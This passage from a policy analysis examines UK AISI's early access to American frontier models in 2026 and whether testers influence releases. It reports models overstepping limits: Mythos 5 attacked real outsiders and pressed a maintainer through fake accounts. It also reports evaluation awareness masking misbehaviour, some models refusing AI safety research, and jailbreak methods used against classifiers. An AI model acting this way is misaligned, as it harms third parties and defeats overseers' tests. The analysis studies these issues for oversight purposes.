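He credited this to "capability, not statute", and argued that anyone who wanted to change a working system should first show that the replacement would do better. He did not rule out a law. He disputed that the short testing window had left UK AISI unable to evaluate the models, citing its results in the companies' own documents, and offered the Business and Trade Committee further details.

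Maynard then asked him whether Britain could prevent a release. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan said, adding that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either. He thinks the country has to understand what is coming and prepare for it. The institute passes what it learns to the security agencies, which can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

This is a reasonable defence of a limited aim. If the main purpose of testing is to warn the government, the institute can succeed without ever delaying a launch. A few days' notice that a model is unusually good at hacking could help the people who defend hospitals and power stations, whatever the developer decides. Many of the critics want the institute to go further and make companies fix or withhold unsafe models, which it plainly lacks the power to do.

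But even a warning system needs reliable access. No other country has obtained access by law, but few have tried, so this doesn't show that a law would fail. Narayan's claim about the three developers was hard to check because he did not define "core" and, six months earlier, had refused to tell another MP which companies had granted access. It also left out xAI and Meta.

Narayan conceded that Britain had a "very tenuous ability" to get hold of models. He blamed the country's failure over 15 years to produce companies of this kind, which had left ministers with fewer options. He saw this as a reason to be careful about changing the system, since Britain might lose the access it had if a law was clumsy. Maynard could fairly take the same words as a reason to change it. Mythos 5.1 launched less than two months after Narayan's remarks.

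## The argument that Washington decides who may test

When the MP Charlie Maynard complained that Britain relied on "the good graces of the Americans", he could have meant the companies or their government. The companies may not be free to choose, because the US government can hurt them in ways that Britain can't. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. A developer might be willing to show UK AISI a model and still refuse because the White House asked it to.

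If the companies decide who may test their models, access should vary by company, because their launch schedules and relationships with the institute differ. If Washington decides, access to all the American developers' models should stop and resume at about the same time, on dates set by American officials. The events of June to November 2026 are the best test so far of these two explanations.

### The summer ban on foreign users

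Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different levels of protection, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents Fable as safe for general use because its safeguards pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic released it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government.

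*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed an export ban after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get round the model's guardrails. Bloomberg described the ban as a block on releasing Anthropic's latest models to any foreign national, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The ban probably came within a week of the launch, since Westminster Brief records a peer complaining on 16 June that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. By early September the administration had restored foreign users' access.

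The ban came too late to stop UK AISI from testing the models before release, but it showed how little weight Washington gave that testing. According to the security company Penligent's summary of a 12 June statement, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had red-teamed Fable for thousands of hours before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department still had doubts. It houses CAISI, so it may have had test results of its own.

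The ban also showed that the US government could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners almost immediately. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI", who urged their governments to respond. After the ban, any White House request to Anthropic would carry an implied threat, even if nobody made an explicit one.

### Who chose the early users

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had started to choose who could use the newest models. The report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter. Until then Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its group of early Mythos users, and OpenAI had run a similar group called Daybreak. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6.

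Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that both companies' partner lists now needed government approval and linked the change to a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. That could be true even if the sources were right, because the administration could let a company release a model and still decide who gets the least protected version.

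If the sources were right, UK AISI could lose access just because officials in Washington approved a list of American organisations and left foreign ones for later, without deciding anything about British testing.

### Mythos 5.1 and Astra

Anthropic released its next pair of models on 1 September. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes one model in two forms, with Fable 5.1 generally available and Mythos 5.1 limited to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Stan quotes the company as saying Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

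UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this, according to Stan. The Cabinet Office told the press only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the Commons about the lack of access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI.

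Two days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested. Jones notes that OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical" on its own scale. So the US was not simply keeping every model with dangerous hacking skills away from British testers.

Anthropic may have had its own reason to hesitate. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, during a UK AISI test, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. This was part of the summer incident that led the institute to pause its riskiest hacking tests. The institute did not report its repairs until 1 October, and a company could reasonably have waited for them before sending a more capable model. But OpenAI still submitted Astra, although its GPT-5.6 Sol had also acted against real targets in UK AISI's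 tests.

A better explanation may be that the two companies released their models differently. Astra went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 went to a list of American organisations. If the government controlled that list, as CNBC's sources suggested in July, UK AISI was one of many foreign bodies left off it. Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the government, which fits this explanation but does not prove that officials told it to exclude the institute.

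The institute could still use Fable 5.1 from launch day, like any other customer. This access had some value because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair says that Fable's classifiers would keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests as a precaution. Refusals would have hidden some of the abilities that the institute wanted to measure, a serious limitation with a model that Anthropic called its strongest yet at hacking. The institute also lost the chance to test before launch, when Anthropic could most easily have acted on its findings.

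### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

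Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. The request is well supported because officials of both governments confirmed it, though none gave their names.

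The senior official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in common software is dangerous to everyone who has not yet fixed them, and each extra organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. But British hospitals and government departments use much of the same software, and the people defending those systems may be warned later if British testers have to wait. The concern also seems selective, since Anthropic had put Fable 5.1 on general sale three weeks earlier. Officials would have had to trust its safeguards much more than they trusted Fable 5's in June.

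#### A request or an order

Politico reported that the White House had "asked" the companies to wait. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says it "ordered" them to stop sharing. "Asked" is probably more accurate, because Politico had spoken to an administration official, while Butcher was summarising reports in other newspapers.

Either way, the White House had leverage because it could punish a company for refusing. In June the administration had taken away Anthropic's foreign users, and it could do so again. In the bargaining model, this pressure makes companies less willing to grant UK AISI access, and better British testers can't reduce that pressure. However, no public account describes an explicit threat, and a company might also comply because it agrees with the government or wants its help with something else.

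The evidence that the companies complied is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Politico, citing the absence of Mythos 5.1 from the British tests, reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Kelly described the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear whether UK AISI saw Sol or Luna before their release.

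#### Whether this was standing policy

The senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The second claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of Astra before that model's release three weeks earlier. The institute had also tested Mythos and Fable before their releases in the spring and early summer.

The statement makes more sense if the policy was for American testers to go first, an arrangement the June executive order had invited developers to make. If OpenAI gave Astra to American officials early enough, they could have finished testing before the British testers' turn. UK AISI had only a short time to test Astra, which would fit a late turn but could have other causes.

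Alternatively, OpenAI may not have followed the policy, or the official may have been describing a new rule as an old one. The White House had to make a request in September, which suggests that not all the companies regarded waiting as normal practice.

### The reversal and the count of 17 days

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, the Telegraph said American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

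Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions, so a single newspaper was the only source for the news of the reversal. UK AISI's later tests make that news much more credible.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it, and may have withdrawn it some days before the Telegraph's report. The gap is 19 days if counted from the launches of 22 September and 40 if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Even 40 days is probably too short, because testing before release would have started in August.

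The 40-day figure is right only if UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1 because of the same American policy. Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic's decision, but dates the order to September. Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, so either the government had approached Anthropic earlier or the company had decided to leave UK AISI out for another reason. The 17-day figure leaves out the one case in which everyone agrees the institute missed a model.

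### Why Washington changed its mind

According to Butcher, The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan was in a better position to lobby than most junior ministers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table because Britain took AI seriously. He added that AI would be a central focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies the following year. American officials who cared about that agenda had some reason to stay on good terms with him.

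The lobbying explanation has the most direct evidence, but it appeared the day before the minister's speech, and British officials had an obvious interest in presenting the reversal as his achievement. Butcher's summary leaves out whom Narayan lobbied and what he told them. Narayan may have persuaded the Americans or asked for something they were already about to do.

American officials may also have wanted the test results. CAISI has a small budget and had already worked with UK AISI on Kimi K3 that year. On 28 September, while the White House request was in force, UK AISI published its findings on Astra's simulated attacks. An administration worried about AI models breaking into its systems should have found those results useful. But the evidence is circumstantial, and officials already knew about UK AISI's skills when they made the request. Those skills help explain why Britain had a good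 case, but not why Washington accepted it in October.

The reversal may have been part of a wider change in the administration. The Reuters story in The Straits Times calls it a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety work. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, but on 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

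Still, a government can make its own companies report incidents while keeping foreign testers away. Butcher describes a continuing disagreement between the United States and Britain, and Washington had moved little, if at all, towards Britain's position. Trump had argued that American developers should largely police themselves and had recently presided over the signing of a self-regulation agreement. Burnham had promised at the United Nations to seek common international safety standards.

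British access may have returned simply because the American testers finished their work, without any change of policy. Politico had described a delay until the US review was complete, and the review of September's models may have ended by early October. But Reuters reported that the administration reversed its decision and allowed sharing before release, which sounds more like a new rule than the end of one review.

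UK AISI's repairs, which it announced ten days before the Telegraph's report, could also have mattered. American officials might well have wanted that reassurance before letting the institute have more capable models. But neither Butcher nor Reuters mentions the repairs, and the repairs would not explain why the official called the American review a policy for every new model.

These explanations are compatible. Narayan could have pointed to the institute's skills and its repairs when he lobbied an administration that had become more receptive. That seems more likely than lobbying or expertise alone, although there is no public record of the conversations. Under any of these explanations, American officials decided to restore access. Britain may have influenced them, but it had no evident way to penalize them for refusing.

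### What UK AISI has tested since

UK AISI has tested at least two major American models released since the reversal.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Tested by UK AISI before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, in a short testing window | Parliamentary evidence |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | The institute's director, in Stan |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | OpenAI's system card |
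| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Press reports of the White House request |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Almost certainly | Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Tested, but the timing is unclear | UK AISI's report of 1 December |

There is only weak, indirect evidence that UK AISI had regained early access by late October. XenoSpectrum reported then that Anthropic and UK AISI had both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, which could have been because of better training or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. UK AISI had evidently seen enough of the newer models' behaviour to have a view, but it could have tested them after their release.

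The evidence for November is much better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Mowshowitz reviewed the system card two days later, and the review's contents list includes UK AISI's testing among the sections on alignment. Testers would have needed the model before launch to get their results into a card that appeared so soon. The section's placement shows that UK AISI tested alignment, but not whether it also had time for a full set of hacking tests.

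OpenAI also gave the institute a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, which is much more access than an ordinary customer gets. But UK AISI's report came out two weeks after OpenAI's system card, so at least some of the work may have happened after the release.

In early September, UK AISI's access varied by company. It tested Astra but not Mythos 5.1, which fits the view that the companies decide, though American control of the Mythos list could also explain the difference. Later that month the White House made the same request to both companies, and by November UK AISI was testing new models from both, which fits the view that Washington decides.

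These events suggest that Washington can block British testing but can't arrange it alone. Even when the White House has no objection, UK AISI needs the developer to agree. Its skills help it get that agreement, but they help less when the White House objects. Narayan's claim in July that Britain had obtained early access through "capability, not statute" may well have been right about the companies, but it left out the American government's ability to overrule them.

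Washington could also make British testing much less useful without banning it, by insisting on testing first. Suppose a developer has a model ready for outside testers 35 days before launch and American officials take the full 30 days that the June order allows. UK AISI would have five days left, or none if the model were ready only 30 days before launch. Developers have little room to add more time because releases are close together. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 just 84 days after Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 followed 69 days later.

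Both governments could test at the same time, which would avoid the problem and let them compare results before launch. The reports of the October reversal say developers may share models with Britain before release, but not whether British testers can start before the Americans finish.

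## Whether test findings change what developers release

Early access can warn a government about a model, but testers have power over developers only if developers act on their findings, including when acting is expensive. A developer can respond to a bad finding in four ways, which run roughly from cheap to costly:

- It can repair the fault and leave the rest of the product alone.
- It can redesign the safeguard so that a whole family of attacks stops working.
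- It can delay the release or narrow it, for example by offering the model to fewer people.
- It can stop the release, or withdraw a model that people are already using.

All sides expect developers to fix the faults that testers find, because developers want them fixed. They disagree about when developers will hold a model back. If technical skill is enough to give testers influence, their findings should sometimes persuade a developer to do so. If testers' access depends on developers' goodwill, developers should fix faults but still release on schedule. If the US government has the real influence, developers should hold models back when American officials tell them to.

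| Outcome | A public example | Who brought it about |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI found them and OpenAI fixed them |
| Redesign | Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Government testers broke them and Anthropic restructured them |
| Narrower release | Mythos 5, for approved users only, June 2026 | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Withdrawal | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government, through export controls |

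### The repairs of 2025

Repairs are the best-documented changes, because the companies were happy to describe them. The fastest was OpenAI's repair of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which took one business day. An intruder could have used the flaws to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, and changed its mind only when it found a way past those protections. CAISI had early access to the product and used it to learn how the system worked, but OpenAI's account suggests that the testers found the flaws later, while attacking the version already on sale.

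This repair made the product safer for people who were already using it. It had no bearing on whether OpenAI launched it.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is closer to testing that shapes a release, because much of it took place before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI says "some" of the institute's reports led to changes, which leaves the share it acted on unclear. OpenAI also used a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against its monitoring systems to measure and improve those systems, and this change has probably outlasted the individual fixes.

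OpenAI also points out that the testers had advantages no criminal would have, such as access to the monitors' reasoning. Some of the failures they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. Fixing those failures is therefore a little less urgent, but UK AISI is more likely to deserve credit for the fixes, since few others could have found the problems.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that spot and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company describes five kinds of result without giving a total or any repair times:

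- The testers misled early classifiers with planted text. Anthropic patched this.
- They built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the usual detection. Anthropic restructured the safeguard.
- They disguised requests with ciphers and similar tricks. Anthropic improved its detection.
- They broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic made targeted improvements to its filters.
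- They built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

The testers found some of these weaknesses before Anthropic deployed the models and others afterwards. Anthropic had therefore released some safeguards with undiscovered weaknesses, which is normal for security software.

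### A redesign, and stronger safeguards overall

Restructuring a safeguard takes more work than patching it, and a company is less likely to do it by coincidence in the same month that a tester recommends it. Anthropic writes that the discovery of the hidden-exchange jailbreak "prompted" the redesign. This is the best evidence in the 2025 accounts that a finding changed a developer's plans. It does not show that the testers had leverage, because Anthropic wanted classifiers that worked and does not report that the redesign delayed a launch.

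UK AISI's own figures suggest that safeguards improved over this period. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and several hours in the later one, about forty times as long. They still broke every system they tested. Two models are a small sample, and defences vary widely between developers, so the forty-fold figure describes what a determined developer can achieve rather than an industry average.

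Anthropic and OpenAI were strengthening their biological safeguards in 2025 under their own safety policies, which require more protection as models become more capable of helping with weapons. The testers probably improved the new safeguards, but the companies had already decided to build them.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that the institute's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of such a decision.

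### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 16 June 2026, a week after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a peer told the House of Lords that UK AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch. Westminster Brief records the peer's claim that some of these could let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". The peer wanted a law letting the institute delay or prevent such a launch.

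The minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested the models but neither accepted nor denied this account of its findings. She pointed to the government's advice to companies and regulators, and said that basic security measures generally make new hacking abilities less effective. She added that existing regulators would continue to handle the risks in their own sectors. When a second peer asked whether Anthropic was fixing a jailbreak that could give Fable's users hacking abilities similar to Mythos's, she replied that the institute gives developers feedback and publishes its findings so that others can respond.

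The first peer's claim seems to contradict Anthropic's statement of 12 June that none of the testers, including UK AISI, had found a universal jailbreak in Fable. Both could be true, because the peer did not say how widely the institute's methods worked. A tester can easily find a trick that extracts one set of instructions but fails on the next, and such a trick would not count as universal. UK AISI also had only interim results, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety than a full test would give. The peer did not name a source, and the minister's silence on the point could reflect confidentiality as much as agreement.

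Even if the peer was right, releasing a model with a known weakness is not necessarily reckless. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so a ban on launching breakable models would stop every launch. A sensible rule would depend on how much skill the attack takes, how much damage it could do and how quickly monitoring would catch the attacker. No publicly known agreement contains such a rule, so a developer can receive a serious finding, decide the remaining risk is acceptable and launch the same week without breaking any promise.

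In the summary of its system card for the two models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best score so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. In prompt injection, hidden instructions hijack a model while it works. The peer was concerned about a related problem, in which a user persuades the model to reveal dangerous information. A model that resists prompt injection can still be vulnerable to this kind of persuasion.

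Anthropic's later decisions are more relevant. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. So if UK AISI did find ways to extract dangerous instructions, Anthropic had either dealt with them before it launched Fable 5 or considered the remaining risk tolerable. Anthropic did choose a "wider safety margin" on hacking for Fable 5.1, but it attributed this to the model's greater ability and did not mention any outside finding.

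### How the June release stopped

The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to foreign nationals, but when the Lords debated the models, the minister agreed that they had become unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. Anthropic presumably could not separate foreign users from American ones in the 90 minutes it reportedly had.

One peer understood that the US government had acted because of security flaws in the model. If so, the sort of safeguard weakness that government testers look for led to a complete withdrawal once a body with legal power acted on it. When UK AISI tested the same models, the known outcomes were feedback to Anthropic and advice to British companies. The two governments may have been worried about different weaknesses, since the peers mentioned both dangerous substances and hacking, but they clearly differed in what they could do about a weakness.

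This case would show test findings stopping a release if the American concern came from CAISI's own evaluation. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department has published anything showing that it did. Anthropic obviously did not want to lose its customers, so the withdrawal is a better example of leverage than any of the repairs. But the leverage came from export law, and the government could have used it based on a tip from a private company.

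### Delays and narrower releases

It is harder to say whether government testers have delayed or narrowed a release. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved users because it was so good at hacking, and UK AISI's tests of the earlier Mythos model may have strengthened the case for caution. But Anthropic had also run its own tests and was working with the US government on the release, so it had other reasons to be cautious.

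Developers have released some models despite adverse findings. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak and before the institute could verify the fix. It made GPT-6 Astra generally available on the same day that it published the institute's findings about simulated attacks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 even as it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after the summer's disclosures, including one by UK AISI, about how models behaved in hacking tests.

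Delays, however, are hard to see from public information. Developers seldom announce launch dates far in advance, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model was held back for two more weeks of training or was always due on that date. To explain the delay, a developer would also have to admit that the first version was unsafe, whereas a quick repair makes both the company and the testers look good. Some delays may therefore be missing from the public record, which probably exaggerates how much of the testers' influence consists of repairs.

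Timing also limits what a finding can change. As Ticong notes, a review after release can still uncover problems, and the developer can patch a filter in a day. Withdrawing a model that businesses have built into their products is much more disruptive, so a finding that might have delayed a launch may lead only to a patch if it comes after release.

### What testers later learned about Mythos 5

UK AISI and Anthropic published some of their most detailed findings on Mythos 5 in October 2026, more than four months after its launch. Both had analysed the July incident, in which the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two teams used different methods but shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence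 than if they had worked separately.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI reconstructed the moment just before the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. When an AI agent works on a long task, its software periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The researchers edited that summary and then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of editing. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

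After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every trial, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Mythos 5 therefore did the wrong thing despite giving the right answer, so it would have passed a safety test made up only of questions. It often justified its actions by treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. For example, it inferred that a project containing instructions for AI coding assistants must belong to an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of bad argument like this one, all favouring carrying on with the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but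 they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that such an attack is easier to prevent than to interrupt. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reproductions of the original run. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers inserted thoughts about harm to real people into its earlier reasoning. After starting the attack, the model stopped unprompted in only 2% of cases, and in 5% when it was told that the developers were real and the approach was wrong.

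Information about harm had little effect once the model had committed to a course of action, whereas the flat prohibition in the British experiment stopped it in 22 of 25 trials. GPT-6 Astra responded similarly when instructions ruled out using the internet. Customers can apply this finding without waiting for the developer to retrain the model, by stating what is off limits when they give an agent a long task. Such instructions are still a poor substitute for a model that can work out for itself that it should not attack strangers.

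### Why newer models behaved better

To see whether other models behaved like Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a defined target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
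| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with more memory. GPT-6 Astra labelled the results it was getting as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it may behave differently when it treats its surroundings as real. Before launching Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. The gap between 8% and 60% suggests that Anthropic's earlier tests missed something important, even allowing for the memory problem.

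Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and the company and the institute explain this differently. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave badly when it doesn't suspect one.

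Suppose Mythos 5.1 attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it did not suspect a test, and never attacked when it did. It would then have to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs for the attack rate to fall from 60% to 0.3%.

Anthropic has measured something similar on other tests by looking inside the model for signs that awareness of being tested affected its behavior. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* on the forum LessWrong. If Mythos 5.1 had suspected a test in only 35% of the British runs, its attack rate would have been 39% on the same assumptions.

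This comparison suggests at least some real improvement, but it is far from decisive. The British scenarios may have looked much more like tests than Anthropic's did, and a model might recognise a test without leaving signs that either method detects. cheema also complains that Anthropic measures how often its models notice tests but does little to estimate how much this changes their behaviour. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot tell how far to discount a good score.

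The disagreement matters for testers' influence because it affects whether they can verify a repair. UK AISI can check a developer's claim to have blocked a jailbreak by running the jailbreak again. It can also rerun its scenarios when a developer says that its model no longer attacks strangers, but a clean result may only mean that the model has learned to recognise the scenarios. Testers will find it hard to insist on a real repair if they cannot distinguish it from an apparent one.

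### Who deserves credit for a change

It is also unclear whether UK AISI had much to do with the improvement. Mythos 5.1 was released only 35 days after the July incident ended, which is enough time to adjust the last stages of training but not to build a new model. Anthropic also had its own reasons to act, since it had reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, five days before the institute's report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces both sets of incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says the company had described both problems in earlier system cards.

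Anthropic would therefore probably have worked on these problems anyway. The institute may have made the work more urgent by providing an alarming example and a way to measure progress. But it did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, and reportedly did not test Opus 5.5 either, so pre-release testing by the institute cannot explain why both models scored so well.

The same difficulty applies to the repairs made in 2025. NIST says these improvements were made "as a result of" CAISI's research and evaluations, carried out in partnership with UK AISI. This has some support, because the companies link particular changes to particular reports. But OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three separate campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report flaws. Those programmes would have found some of the same faults a few weeks later.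 In such cases, the officials' contribution was to make the systems safer a few weeks sooner, which is valuable but less than full credit for the repair.

Changes in a model's behaviour are harder still to attribute. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with AI safety research. AISI later tested unreleased versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 with an improved set of tests. Any difference in refusals between the two rounds could come from the institute's feedback, the new tests, or Anthropic's ordinary wish to sell models that do what customers ask.

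Secrecy hides evidence both for and against UK AISI's influence on what companies release. The institute may have persuaded a company to drop a dangerous feature that the public never heard of, and neither party would have much reason to announce it. A company may also have read a serious report and done nothing. The hidden record very likely contains both successes and failures, though the institute's defenders tend to assume successes and its critics failures.

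### Evidence that would separate influence from coincidence

The simplest useful evidence would be a comparison of what the officials found with what the company found by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's own team finds 20 weaknesses in a safeguard. UK AISI, working separately, finds 12, and eight of them are on both lists. The institute has then contributed four weaknesses that the company missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many there are altogether. UK AISI found eight of the company's 20, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all weaknesses, its 12 imply a total of 30. The two teams together have found 24, so about six remain. (This assumes that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the obvious ones, more than six remain.)

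The comparison works only if the teams do not share notes beforehand, and in practice they do. Anthropic gave the government testers a list of known weaknesses, which ruled out a fair measure of overlap. However, if the testers reported a weakness that was not on the list, Anthropic probably did not know about it at the time, although it might still have found it later.

Autumn 2026 provides a rough natural experiment because UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but not Mythos 5.1. If the institute's testing matters, outsiders should find more serious weaknesses after launch in the models it missed than in comparable models it tested. There are too few models for a firm answer. American testers and the companies' own staff also still tested the models the institute missed, so the comparison could at best show what British testing adds to that other testing.

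Neither method would reveal whether a developer had delayed a launch. To make delays visible, the developer could record its planned launch date, intended users and safeguards before the testers report, and deposit the plan with an independent body. That body could publish the plan months later, once it was no longer commercially sensitive, alongside a record of what actually happened. A developer that launched on the planned day despite a serious finding would be expected to explain why. If a developer waited three weeks, and its internal messages showed that it had not wanted to, that would be evidence that the testers had leverage, which the repairs of 2025 cannot provide.

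## Whether developers and testers could do without each other

A tester without legal powers could still press a developer to change or delay a model if nobody else could test it. Anthropic had other testers in September 2026, when it launched Mythos 5.1 after tests by its own staff and American organisations, but not by UK AISI. The company suffered no obvious harm.

UK AISI also kept working that month, publishing its findings on GPT-6 Astra and finishing the first stage of repairs to its testing systems. Both sides can evidently manage without each other for a few weeks. Over longer periods, the balance between them depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it could get by working alone or with somebody else.

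### Who else could test a model

AISI wrote at the end of 2025 that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". Other testers could make a similar claim. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, a British firm, looks for models that deceive people. Irregular, a security company, runs hacking tests, and Gray Swan specialises in jailbreaks and prompt injection.

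The entries below on independence and credibility are judgements. Speed is the hardest quality to compare, because few testing agreements are public.

| Tester | Main skill | Classified knowledge | Independence | Speed | Public credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
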